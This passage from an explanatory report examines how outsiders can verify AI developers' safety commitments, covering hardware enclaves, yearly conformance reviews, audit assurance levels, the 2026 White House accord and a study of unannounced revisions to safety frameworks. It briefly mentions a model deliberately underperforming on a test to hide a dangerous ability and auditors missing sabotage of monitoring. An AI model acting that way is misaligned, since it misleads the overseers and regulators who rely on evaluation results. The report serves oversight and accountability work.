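Schnabl and colleagues' prototype was slow and expensive because it ran on ordinary processors, not on GPUs, the chips that normally run large models. Processing 100,000 tokens, or pieces of text, cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on ordinary processors without one and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, but the paper's headline figure is 21.7 times, which matches the cost of ordinary processors without the enclave relative to the GPU.

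The researchers also had to compress the model, a small version of Llama 3.1, to fit it into memory. The compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model on a GPU. A hardware report could prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two would get the same score.

GPU enclaves have greatly reduced the computing overhead. Trask and colleagues, citing a 2023 source, put the overhead of their method below 5 per cent. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports an overhead of about 3 per cent for a 229-billion-parameter model running on eight GPUs. Poorly configured systems lost 30 to 40 per cent. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and they tested only speed, not security.

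Asad and Grunseid's results also supersede the April report in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that GPU enclaves could not run workloads across several GPUs. They used a single server, though, so the cost of testing a model spread over many servers is less certain. For models that fit on one server, the larger expense will probably be the time engineers spend preparing public software that both sides are willing to trust.

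### What outsiders still have to trust

Enclaves move trust from the developer to the companies that make and house the chips. Trask and colleagues' guarantees depend on the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not colluding. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that cloud providers must also protect the machines from physical attacks. In the Gemini pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud service, so the auditors depended on the developer for physical security. An independent cloud provider would make the result more convincing.

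Attackers can sometimes extract secrets from an enclave by measuring its power use or timing. The cryptography built into a chip can also become obsolete, and the owner may then have to replace the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makes of hardware so that readers can choose which report to trust. But this would make a leak of the model and the questions more likely, because a flaw in any one of the systems could expose them.

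Even with flawless hardware, an enclave would certify an uninformative score, such as one from a test that was too easy or on which the model deliberately underperformed to hide a dangerous ability. The auditor and regulator still have to choose the test and decide what score is acceptable.

The same applies to the recruitment tool. An enclave could count the applicants over 50 in dataset B and sign the total without showing the buyer anyone's application. The buyer would no longer have to rely on the supplier's tick, but would still need to know whether the recorded ages were correct and how many older applicants would be enough.

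## How is a yearly conformance review carried out?

A reviewer has to read internal records and talk to staff to find out whether anyone at the company read a model's test score before releasing the model, because an enclave can confirm the score but not who read it. By May 2025 Anthropic and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, had promised to commission outside reviews of whether they follow their safety frameworks. In September 2026 six large companies made an agreement with the White House to undergo independent audits, though it isn't yet clear what the auditors will check.

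### Six choices before a review starts

A company has to decide who will review it, what information the reviewers will see, how they will assess it, what the company will disclose, how it will respond to failures, and when reviews will take place. Homewood and colleagues suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option for each decision, and companies can mix them.

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
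|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| Information | High-level documents, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Also internal procedures and reports, and staff interviews | Also evidence of daily practice, test results, system logs and the models themselves |
| Assessment | Grade the framework's promises as written | Turn the main promises into a short list of checks | Turn the promises into a detailed list of checks |
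| Disclosure | Announce that a review took place | Publish the overall result and share a summary privately with customers, industry bodies and government | Publish the summary and share detailed results privately |
| Response to failures | Delay nothing | Delay some activities, such as releases, until the company fixes problems in a few key areas | Do the same for a wider set of key areas |
| Timing | No fixed schedule | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

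The group thought the minimalist and more ambitious options were feasible for a leading developer's first review. Outsiders would learn very little from the minimalist package, though. A reviewer can find out from an organisation chart and board minutes who is supposed to run a test, but not whether anyone ran it. The company could still truthfully announce that a Big Four firm had reviewed its framework.

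Some choices also limit others. If a company shows reviewers only high-level documents, it gains little by hiring AI specialists, and the reviewers won't have the records they need to work through a detailed list of checks.

### Who should do the review?

No single type of firm has all the necessary skills. The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have long experience of compliance work and handling confidential information, but they know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well, but as of May 2025 they had no experience of conformance reviews. Specialist AI audit firms mostly examine products built on AI models, not the companies that develop the models. Law firms are good at interviewing staff, but in many countries legal privilege can keep their findings confidential, which benefits the company more than the public.

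Homewood and colleagues also considered consultancies and security auditors, but their two more demanding packages pair an accounting firm with AI specialists. The accounting firm could lead the review and hire the specialists as subcontractors. This costs more to arrange, and staff may not know which firm is responsible for what, so the contract should make one firm responsible for the conclusion.

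The developer chooses and pays its reviewer, and a reviewer that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The temptation is probably greatest for a small firm that gets much of its revenue from one developer. A firm that also sells the developer consulting or model evaluations has more to lose by upsetting it. Homewood and colleagues recommend choosing a reviewer that sells the developer nothing else. They also note that well-known auditors have a reputation to protect.

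For stronger protection, Brundage and colleagues would standardise contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, make people wait before moving between auditors and developers, and require auditors to disclose financial ties. For the third of their four assurance levels, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. They also call for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation.

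These rules would be hard to apply at first. Much of the expertise in testing frontier models is in firms that already work with developers, so a strict ban on other paid work could exclude some of the best-qualified reviewers. A company could use such a firm as a subcontractor while a lead reviewer without those ties writes the conclusion.

### What may the reviewer see?

More access lets a reviewer reach firmer conclusions, but it also gives the reviewer more confidential information that could leak. Internal procedures and approval emails can show that a company has a rule and used it in a particular case. Interviews, meetings and walkthroughs (where a reviewer follows a task from start to finish) can uncover unwritten habits. Test results and system logs let a reviewer check the company's claims against the original data.

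Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That figure covers all kinds of third parties, so it doesn't show how often reviewers cause leaks. But model weights are valuable enough to steal, and even a release schedule is commercially sensitive. Companies can have reviewers read documents in a supervised room, log each file they open, give each reviewer access only to what they need, and vet reviewers as they would new employees. Brundage and colleagues add that a company can lend auditors monitored laptops or split the most sensitive material among them.

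Companies could also use secrecy as an excuse to withhold awkward evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can, and that an independent body settle disputes.

Staff may also withhold information. They may fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. Those who own shares could lose money if a bad finding delays a launch. The company also has reason to be cautious, because a written finding that it knew about a danger and did nothing could later help prove negligence.

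Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous surveys, private interviews, whistleblower protections and a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements allow. They also cite evidence that employees sometimes tell auditors about problems they haven't raised with senior management, so an outside review may uncover more problems than an internal one.

A reviewer can also compare interviews with other records. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff can report possible breaches anonymously, and the board receives a quarterly update on these reports. If nobody mentions a problem in interviews but the board's updates cover several reports, the reviewer should ask why.

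### From a promise to a finding

The cheapest way to assess conformance is to grade each promise as the company wrote it. Outsiders can easily follow the results, but two reviewers might interpret the same promise differently. Alternatively, the company or an outside firm can turn each promise into controls, which are policies, procedures or technical measures that reduce a risk. The reviewer then tests a random sample of the controls.

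Homewood and colleagues give the example of an objective to keep a safety case accurate after a model's release. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. Their five sample controls include naming two people to monitor the safety case and reviewing the threats every quarter. The reviewer marks each control "yes" or "no".

Another method grades the maturity of a company's processes on a five-step scale from improvised to excellent. A company that makes a few irregular forecasts of its models' abilities would score near the bottom, while one that forecasts consistently and uses the results in decisions would reach the third step, a common target. Such grading can help a company improve, but Homewood and colleagues think it probably goes beyond what a conformance review requires, since a review needs only one pass mark.

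Anthropic's promise to publish a risk report every three to six months is a good candidate for controls. It appears in version 3.4 of the company's scaling policy, which replaced version 3.3 on 8 July 2026. Each report must cover some internal models and every model that was publicly available on a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication.

The reviewer first has to decide how to measure the three to six months that Anthropic promised between reports. The natural reading is that the interval runs from the publication of one report to the publication of the next. The six-month limit matters more, since an early report leaves nobody less informed. The reviewer could therefore set each deadline six calendar months after the last report.

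In this invented example, a company's review year runs from 1 February to 31 January. The company published one report on 10 January, shortly before the year began, and two more during the year, on 2 July and 16 January.

| Control | Evidence | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named employee warns managers eight weeks before each deadline | Job description, emails | Find a warning for each report | Failed: no warning for the January report |
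| The company publishes each report within six months of the last | Web page, publishing log | Compare the dates | Failed: the report due on 2 January appeared on 16 January |
| The coverage date is no more than 30 days before publication | The two reports | Count the days | Passed: 24 and 27 days |
| Each report covers every publicly available model | Release records, list of models on sale | Compare them with the reports | Passed |
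| The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve each report first | Signed approvals, publishing log | Compare the dates | Passed |
| The public version discloses every redaction | Public and unredacted versions | Read them side by side | Passed |

The reviewer might write the main finding like this:

> The company did not meet the requirement to publish risk reports on time. One report was due on 2 January, and the company published it on 16 January. The employee who tracked the deadline left in October, and nobody took over the task. The company should name a deputy.

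Anyone could have noticed the delay by comparing the dates on the company's website. The reviewer also explains the delay and checks approvals, redactions and the list of models, which outsiders couldn't do.

Internal models are harder to review because Anthropic has to include one in a report only after determining that it could pose certain risks significantly greater than those of models in earlier reports. A reviewer can check whether someone considered each internal model and recorded a decision, but judging whether the decision was right would take an adequacy review.

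### What the public would read

The same finding would look very different at each level of disclosure.

| What the company discloses | What the public might read |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing |
| That a review took place | "An independent firm has reviewed whether we followed our safety policy in the year to 31 January." |
| The overall result | "An independent firm found that we met most of the commitments it tested." |
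| A summary report | "The company passed four of six controls on risk reports. It published one report late." |
| A detailed report | "The company published one report 14 days late because nobody had taken over the task of tracking the deadline. It has since named a deputy." |

The bare announcement would be equally true if the company had failed every control. Similarly, the World Association of Nuclear Operators keeps the results of its reviews confidential, but a nuclear power plant can announce that it has had one. Confidentiality may encourage staff to speak openly, and Homewood and colleagues make the same argument for keeping AI reviews private. But it also means outsiders can't tell a good result from a bad one.

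A summary gives them more, provided the company doesn't leave out the bad findings. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the reviewer could write the summary. In the example above, the company could safely publish even the detailed finding, since it contains no technical secret. But until it had fixed a weakness in how it stores model weights, the company might reasonably publish only that it had failed a security control.

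The company also has to decide what a failure should delay. A report that is two weeks late hardly justifies postponing a new model, but a skipped test for biological weapons might. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies could define the key areas, and the actions they would delay, before the review begins. Otherwise managers will have to decide while a finished model is waiting for release. Even with rules set in advance, a company in a hurry may make a superficial fix, so the reviewer should test the fix before the delay ends.

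A fixed yearly date makes it harder for a company to put off the review until its records look good. But staff may follow the rules more carefully around the review and relax afterwards. A review before each major release would prompt that extra care when it is most useful, though companies are likely to resist anything that could delay a launch.

### A promise that nobody can test

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for improving its safeguards. The company promises to "strive to avoid" making these goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. If it missed a security goal and then lowered it, the reviewer would have to judge how hard the company had tried and whether the missed goal was the only reason for the change. Managers could reply that they now understand the risk better, which the policy accepts as a reason for changing a goal. Logs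 and approval forms are unlikely to settle the matter, so the reviewer would probably have to write "unable to determine".

Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing vague commitments with rules that take effect under stated conditions. For instance, a company could promise that if it lowers a goal, it will publish the old goal, the new one and the reason within 30 days. A reviewer could easily check whether the company kept that promise, although the company could lower every goal and still pass. Anthropic already requires something similar in its risk reports, which must each discuss changes to the roadmap and any goals the company missed.

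Anthropic has found specific lists of safeguards for future models "overly rigid", because it can't yet know which safeguards those models will need. That is a reasonable argument against choosing safeguards far in advance, but a much weaker one against fixing deadlines, naming the person responsible and keeping records, because none of these depends on how the technology develops.

### What each assurance level could rule out

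Reviewers who test the same controls can do very different amounts of checking. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, which show how much a reviewer's conclusions depend on access.

| Level | What auditors can see | What they could detect | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several versions of one system through its programming interface, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; statements by managers | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems |
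| 2 | Some internal workings of key systems; samples of training and test logs; incident and decision records; staff in several departments | Careless practice; selective reporting of good test results | Problems in records they didn't sample; long-running concealment |
| 3 | The full internals of all models; relevant staff and decisions; detailed records of computing use over several years | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Sabotage of the monitoring system; collusion among several parties |
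| 4 | Tamper-evident records across the company's computers; hardware checks; surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

One control requires each risk report to cover every publicly available model. At level 1, the auditor would largely accept the company's list of models. At level 2, the auditor could sample deployment records and use statistical "signatures" to check that the models customers use are the ones the company tested. At level 3, the auditor could compare the list with records of computing use to look for major training runs the company hadn't mentioned.

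A developer may have many versions of its models, including previews for partners, versions adapted for one customer and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor could correctly find that the best-known model is well controlled and never learn about a riskier one. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness" and give it as one reason to audit the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

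In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become achievable by mid-2026 if companies invested in standard methods and in protecting intellectual property. They thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but called both dates uncertain. They estimated that audits at level 3 or 4 could cost several million dollars a year.

Auditing methods may also fall behind the models. If a developer switches on a new tool or loosens a filter a week after the auditor leaves, the auditor's conclusion may no longer be correct. Brundage and colleagues propose that each conclusion list its assumptions and lapse when an important one no longer holds. They suggest reviewing slow-changing matters, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. Releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews, and software would continuously monitor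 the system's behavior for changes.

On this view, a yearly conformance review is well suited to the promise about risk reports, because approvals and publishing schedules don't change from week to week. It is much less suited to a claim that a safety filter works.

### What Anthropic and G42 have promised

Under Section 4 of its current policy, Anthropic will commission a third party "on approximately an annual basis" to assess whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. This conformance review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It could therefore cover whether risk reports appeared on time, but not whether their conclusions were sound.

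The clause sets the timing only roughly and leaves most other choices open. Anthropic doesn't list the "main" commitments, so somebody will have to decide which ones count. The clause doesn't specify the type of reviewer, the records they will see or what happens if they find a breach. It also doesn't promise that the result will be published, or even that Anthropic will announce that a review took place.

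The policy doesn't list any completed reviews. In May 2025, Homewood and colleagues recorded the commitments by Anthropic and G42 but didn't report a finished review by either company. An outsider who wants to know whether Anthropic has kept the promise should ask for the reviewer's name, the period covered and the list of commitments tested. Anthropic could provide all three without revealing anything about its models.

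Anthropic also promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out the policy. Internal reviewers know the company better and can fix simple problems before an outside firm arrives, which makes the outside review cheaper. But they can't give the public an independent opinion.

### Outside review of the risk reports

Outside reviewers assess Anthropic's risk reports under a separate procedure. They consider whether a report contains enough information and strong reasoning, which of its main claims they disagree with, and how the company could further reduce the risks. This is much closer to an adequacy review than to a check of deadlines and approvals.

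Anthropic must commission such a review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A model also qualifies if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of automated research, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress. A report is significantly redacted if someone who read only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agreed with its conclusions. Anthropic's leaders or its Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether a report is significantly redacted.

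A heavily redacted report on a slightly less capable model would therefore not need an outside review. When this narrow rule appeared in February 2026, Williams and Freund criticised it in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They warned that Anthropic would in effect be "grading its own homework", because it sets its goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic argues that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review. Williams and Freund answer that Anthropic could help create them by committing to work with them. They still welcomed the reports, especially for covering some internal models and explaining why the company decided to go ahead.

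The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review, which partly addresses their criticism, although the review may be private. The Trust must also approve the choice of reviewer.

The rules on access are stronger than the rule on when a review must happen. Reviewers must have experience testing for dangerous capabilities. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic must send the reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust. It will ask them to publish comments within 30 days of receiving the report.

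Anthropic can redact the public version for legal reasons or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy. It must disclose each redaction and aims to justify it briefly. Outside reviewers see far more, since Anthropic can withhold material from them only if it must do so to obey the law or preserve its legal rights, not just because the material is sensitive.

Reviewers then comment publicly on whether the stated reasons for the redactions are convincing and whether any redaction matters to their own disagreements with the report, without revealing the redacted text. They must not disclose confidential information, but they can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. A reader who can't see a redacted paragraph could still learn that an independent expert thought it should be public.

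However, Anthropic may divide a report among several reviewers, as long as at least one of them sees each part. This limits the damage from a leak and lets specialists read what they know best. But perhaps no outsider will read the whole argument, and everyone could miss a weakness visible only when the sections on security and misalignment are read together. At least 200 Anthropic staff receive the full report, which provides some protection against this.

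### The White House accord

Six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, but reports from December list SpaceX instead of xAI. The companies agreed to adopt internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, accept independent audits, and have a board-level committee review progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it.

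The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, The Jerusalem Post reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls, including controls to stop models accessing systems in unexpected ways |
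| 31 January 2027 | Bring basic company standards for these controls into force |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) reports that the companies must draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December.

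A company can meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A firm hired on 31 December would have only a month before the board committee is due to meet. Brundage and colleagues' estimates suggest that a month might be enough for a level 1 audit of one system, but not for a level 2 audit. The first board reviews will probably rely mainly on reports from the company's own staff.

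It is also unclear what the auditors will measure the companies against. "Monitor model safety" could mean testing models, checking whether a company follows its safety framework, or checking whether it keeps the promises in the accord. An auditor hired only to test models might never check whether a risk report was late. The board committee has a clearer task, which is to review compliance with the accord, but its members sit on the board of the company they review.

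The companies agreed to announce their processes for introducing internal controls, so the public should at least see those. None of the dated commitments that Stan lists requires a company to publish its auditor's report or the committee's conclusions. An Illinois law will require large developers to post redacted audit reports once its audit requirements take effect in 2028. Until then, a signatory could make its audit much more useful to outsiders by naming the auditor and publishing the criteria, the period covered and the list of failed controls.

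## Can outsiders see when a published commitment changes?

Outsiders can usually find a developer's latest safety framework, but the developer often doesn't disclose everything that has changed since the previous version. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, found that companies' explanations clearly identified only 36 per cent of the material changes to their commitments.

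These changes affect what an attestation means, because a developer that measures itself against its own rules can also rewrite them. Microsoft, for example, used to promise to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months. A company that held one discussion a year would have broken the first promise but kept the second. Microsoft's list of changes mentioned "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which didn't show readers that the interval had doubled.

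### How the study worked

Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and any explanations the companies had published for their revisions. Seven of the twelve had issued more than one numbered or dated version: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the South Korean internet company Naver. Zhu compared the old and new texts in twelve revisions and recorded what happened to 710 commitments, counting a commitment once for each revision it went through.

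A commitment is any statement that binds the company to a practice, however weakly, from "must" down to "may". Each one could be unchanged, stronger, weaker, removed, moved to another document or new. A change was material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who was involved, the strength of the obligation, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Changing "we will" to "we may" is material, but renumbering a section isn't. Zhu counted a commitment as weaker if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another.

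Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would learn about each material change.

| Category | What the explanation tells a reader | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | What changed and in which direction | Meta reported changing its response to "high" risk from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Partly announced | The subject, but not the direction or substance | Microsoft mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" |
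| Silent | Nothing that identifies the change | OpenAI weakened a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access, but didn't list the change |

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the explanation doesn't identify. Zhu calculates it in two ways:

- strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

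Microsoft's February 2026 revision contained 21 material changes. The company announced 3, partly announced 5 and did not announce 13. Its strict rate is (13 + 5) ÷ 21, or 86 per cent, and its lenient rate is 13 ÷ 21, or 62 per cent. Both are the highest in the study, but with so few changes, reclassifying one would move either rate by about five percentage points.

### What companies left out

xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions, so Zhu didn't calculate a rate for them. The other eight revisions contained 392 material changes. Companies were silent or only partly clear about 252 of them, a strict rate of 64 per cent, and completely silent about 118, a lenient rate of 30 per cent. For the 134 changes in between, a reader would know roughly where to look but would have to compare the texts to find out what had happened.

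The rates depend on how finely the coder divides a framework. If a company weakens three related promises and mentions only their general subject, that could count as three partly announced changes or as one. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of individual commitments, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent.

The rates also give every change the same weight. When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3.0 in February 2026, it explained at length why it was giving up its unilateral commitments to pause, but didn't mention dropping a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Most readers would care more about the first change. But companies have also failed to mention important changes. Anthropic had made a general promise to pause scaling or delay deployment when its safety procedures fell behind.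 In 2024 it replaced this with a promise to "act promptly" to reduce the risk, and Zhu found no mention of the change in the company's explanation.

Excluding new commitments, 230 of 306 material changes (75 per cent) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Companies also added 173 commitments, and with those included, the share falls to about 48 per cent, so the frameworks as a whole did not necessarily weaken by anything close to 75 per cent. Some of the 230 changes may also be justified. Williams and Freund argue that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow.

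That argument only works if the company is open about what it has weakened. On the strict measure, companies failed to announce 70 per cent of weakenings, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent. Companies were about as likely to leave out a strengthening altogether as a weakening, but they were vaguer about the weakenings they did mention. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly by AI progress speeding up to, say, twice its 2020–2024 rate. It later dropped the figure, referring only to "historical rates", and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

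None of this shows that anyone meant to hide a change. Changelog writers may describe the main themes of a revision and overlook individual sentences. Zhu notes that such oversights wouldn't explain why weakenings are harder to see, and suggests that organisations tend to advertise the rules they add and say less about the ones they loosen. That explanation is still tentative because the difference appears only on the strict measure.

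### How reliable are the figures?

The study's main weakness is that only Zhu and several language models coded the changes. Anthropic's Claude helped with the first round. For the checks, Claude models coded all 710 commitments three more times, recoded 249 disputed ones without seeing the earlier answers, and coded a separate sample of 50. Zhu made the final decisions. Models from one company may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people. Anthropic also wrote two of the eight revisions with explanations, which account for 165 of the 392 changes.

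The models mostly agreed with Zhu about which changes were material, but agreed less about whether a company had announced a change. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two models that coded the sample scored 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu's answers, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced.

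After the checks, the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent because Zhu reclassified many silent changes as partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent, so it is the safer figure to quote. Zhu has released the coding materials, so another researcher could have people repeat the work. The study also has no comparison group, and 64 per cent might be normal for documents of this kind.

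### Four kinds of explanation

Companies explain their revisions in very different ways. The most complete explanation is a redline, a copy of the document with every insertion and deletion marked.

| Form | Example | What a reader learns | Strict rate for this form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redline | Anthropic's version 3.1, April 2026 | Every edit, but not which ones matter | 0 per cent, by definition |
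| Itemised changelog | OpenAI's version 2, April 2025 | Twelve listed items, for a revision with 42 material changes | 61 per cent |
| Narrative post | Anthropic's version 3.0, February 2026 | The reasons for the rewrite, and 28 of its 86 material changes | 70 per cent |
| No explanation | xAI's revision of June 2026 | Nothing about its 44 material changes | Not calculated |

A redline can show changes that a developer's own summary leaves out. Anthropic's notes on version 3.1 of its policy described two "minor updates", which it said did not significantly change the policy's substance, and some smaller edits for style and clarity. Zhu found five material changes, four of them weakenings, and the redline marks all five. One of them, a change to the comparison that determines whether an internal model has to appear in a risk report, was in neither the notes nor the changelog. But the redline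 takes work to read, because it has fifteen blocks of edits, six of them purely editorial, and readers have to work out which of the others weaken a commitment.

Anthropic has published redlines for five of the eight revisions to its policy, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision that Zhu traced. A list of dropped commitments would have been readable even if, as Anthropic might argue, a redline of a complete rewrite would have been nearly unreadable. Anthropic instead published a long essay, in which it also credited the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks.

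If a developer doesn't explain a change, readers have to compare the full texts themselves. Between December 2025 and June 2026, xAI dropped a rule that a model could be deployed only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. It replaced the figure with a general standard of acceptable risk.

The difference between changelogs and narrative posts could be due to chance, since there were only eight revisions to compare. Explanations with more separate items tended to have lower strict rates, and word count mattered less. But the link with the number of items almost disappears after allowing for the size of the revision.

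Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list every material change and its direction. SB 53 calls for a justification and the EU Code for a changelog, and a company can satisfy either with a general description. The strict rate was 60 per cent for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67 per cent for the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to judge the act's effect. Under Zhu's proposal, the company would still decide which changes to list as material. A redline published with the list would let readers check for omissions.

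### Withdrawn and replaced versions

A reader can check a changelog only if the old text is still available. Anthropic issued four versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses for SB 53, between 19 December 2025 and 24 July 2026. The framework's changelog describes all four, but Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the first three from its portal.

According to the changelog, Anthropic revised the risk tiers in all four of the framework's categories in March 2026. Without the earlier text, outsiders cannot tell whether the tiers became stricter or looser. If California's attorney general alleged that Anthropic broke its framework that April, the public could not read the rules that applied then unless somebody had kept a copy.

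Companies have also replaced files without changing the version number or date on them. Zhu found nine cases, most of them harmless. Google DeepMind, for instance, corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname. More seriously, by 28 March 2025 Meta had replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a different text under the same number, so a citation to version 1.1 no longer shows which text is meant. The new text no longer covered models that merely matched the capabilities of existing frontier models, and the trigger for withholding a model changed from "a catastrophic outcome" to "a threat scenario".

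An attestation can also become outdated when the company changes a document that the attestation refers to. Anthropic last updated its voluntary commitments page on 23 July 2026, and the compliance framework mentioned there changed the next day. A developer can avoid confusion by giving the version and date of every document it uses as criteria.

### Renewal by date or by event

A yearly attestation can quickly become outdated. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Version 2.2 applied until February, and Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December. A reviewer covering January to November 2026 would therefore have to apply six versions, each to the period when it was in force.

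The models changed quickly too. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos in April, and by 1 July anyone could use Fable 5, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). By September, Zhu was using Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 to code the changes. An attestation signed in January could not have covered test results for any of these models.

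The pace may now slow. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. But a pause on general release doesn't necessarily stop a company from changing its internal models or updating those already on sale.

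The alternative to a fixed date is to renew the attestation when something happens that could make it wrong.

| Reason for renewal | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Anyone can see when a renewal is late | The models and rules may change several times in between |
| A new model | The attestation covers what customers are about to use | The company may call the model an update |
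| A serious incident | The company re-examines a claim that may have failed | Outsiders may not know about the incident |
| A change in the rules | The attestation refers to the current criteria | The company may judge the change too small to count |

Google's framework shows why it matters who decides whether a commitment has been triggered. Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released an update to Gemini's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Google first said its evaluations of the older model still applied, then said it had also run additional ones.

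A numerical trigger leaves less room for argument. Anthropic's policy used to require a full assessment when a model was notably more capable, defined as a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with efficiency improvements. Six months' worth of improvements to a model after its main training also triggered an assessment. In version 3.0, the company replaced these triggers with regular risk reports. It announced the new schedule but not the end of the fourfold rule.

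Developers could combine yearly reviews with reviews triggered by important changes, as Brundage and colleagues propose for audits. The yearly review would catch changes that nobody thought important enough to trigger one. METR's (2025) template for a framework that follows SB 53 and the EU Code includes sections for assessment triggers and a changelog.

### The Midas Project's monitor

AI companies don't announce every change to their policies, so outsiders have begun keeping their own records. The Midas Project, a non-profit, runs the AI Policy Watchtower, which logs both announced and unannounced edits.

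In early 2025 the project noticed that Anthropic had deleted several commitments from its Transparency Hub. The company had made them in 2023 under an agreement with the Biden administration. They included pledges to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark then said the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments.

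The deletion therefore did not prove that Anthropic had abandoned the pledges. But new visitors would no longer have learned about them from the page, and Clark might not have clarified the company's position if nobody had noticed the change.

The project also campaigns. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) covers the project's complaint that OpenAI hadn't published promised risk assessments. Readers can accept the project's record of an edit without sharing its view of the company. The Watchtower doesn't measure what share of changes companies fail to announce, which Zhu's study tries to do.

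### Checking a page with archived copies and hashes

Anyone can monitor a page in much the same way:

1. Save the page and any PDF it links to, with the address, date and version number. A copy in the Internet Archive is better evidence than a private one, because other people can check it.
2. Compute a hash of each file, the short fingerprint that software also uses to check signed compliance cards.
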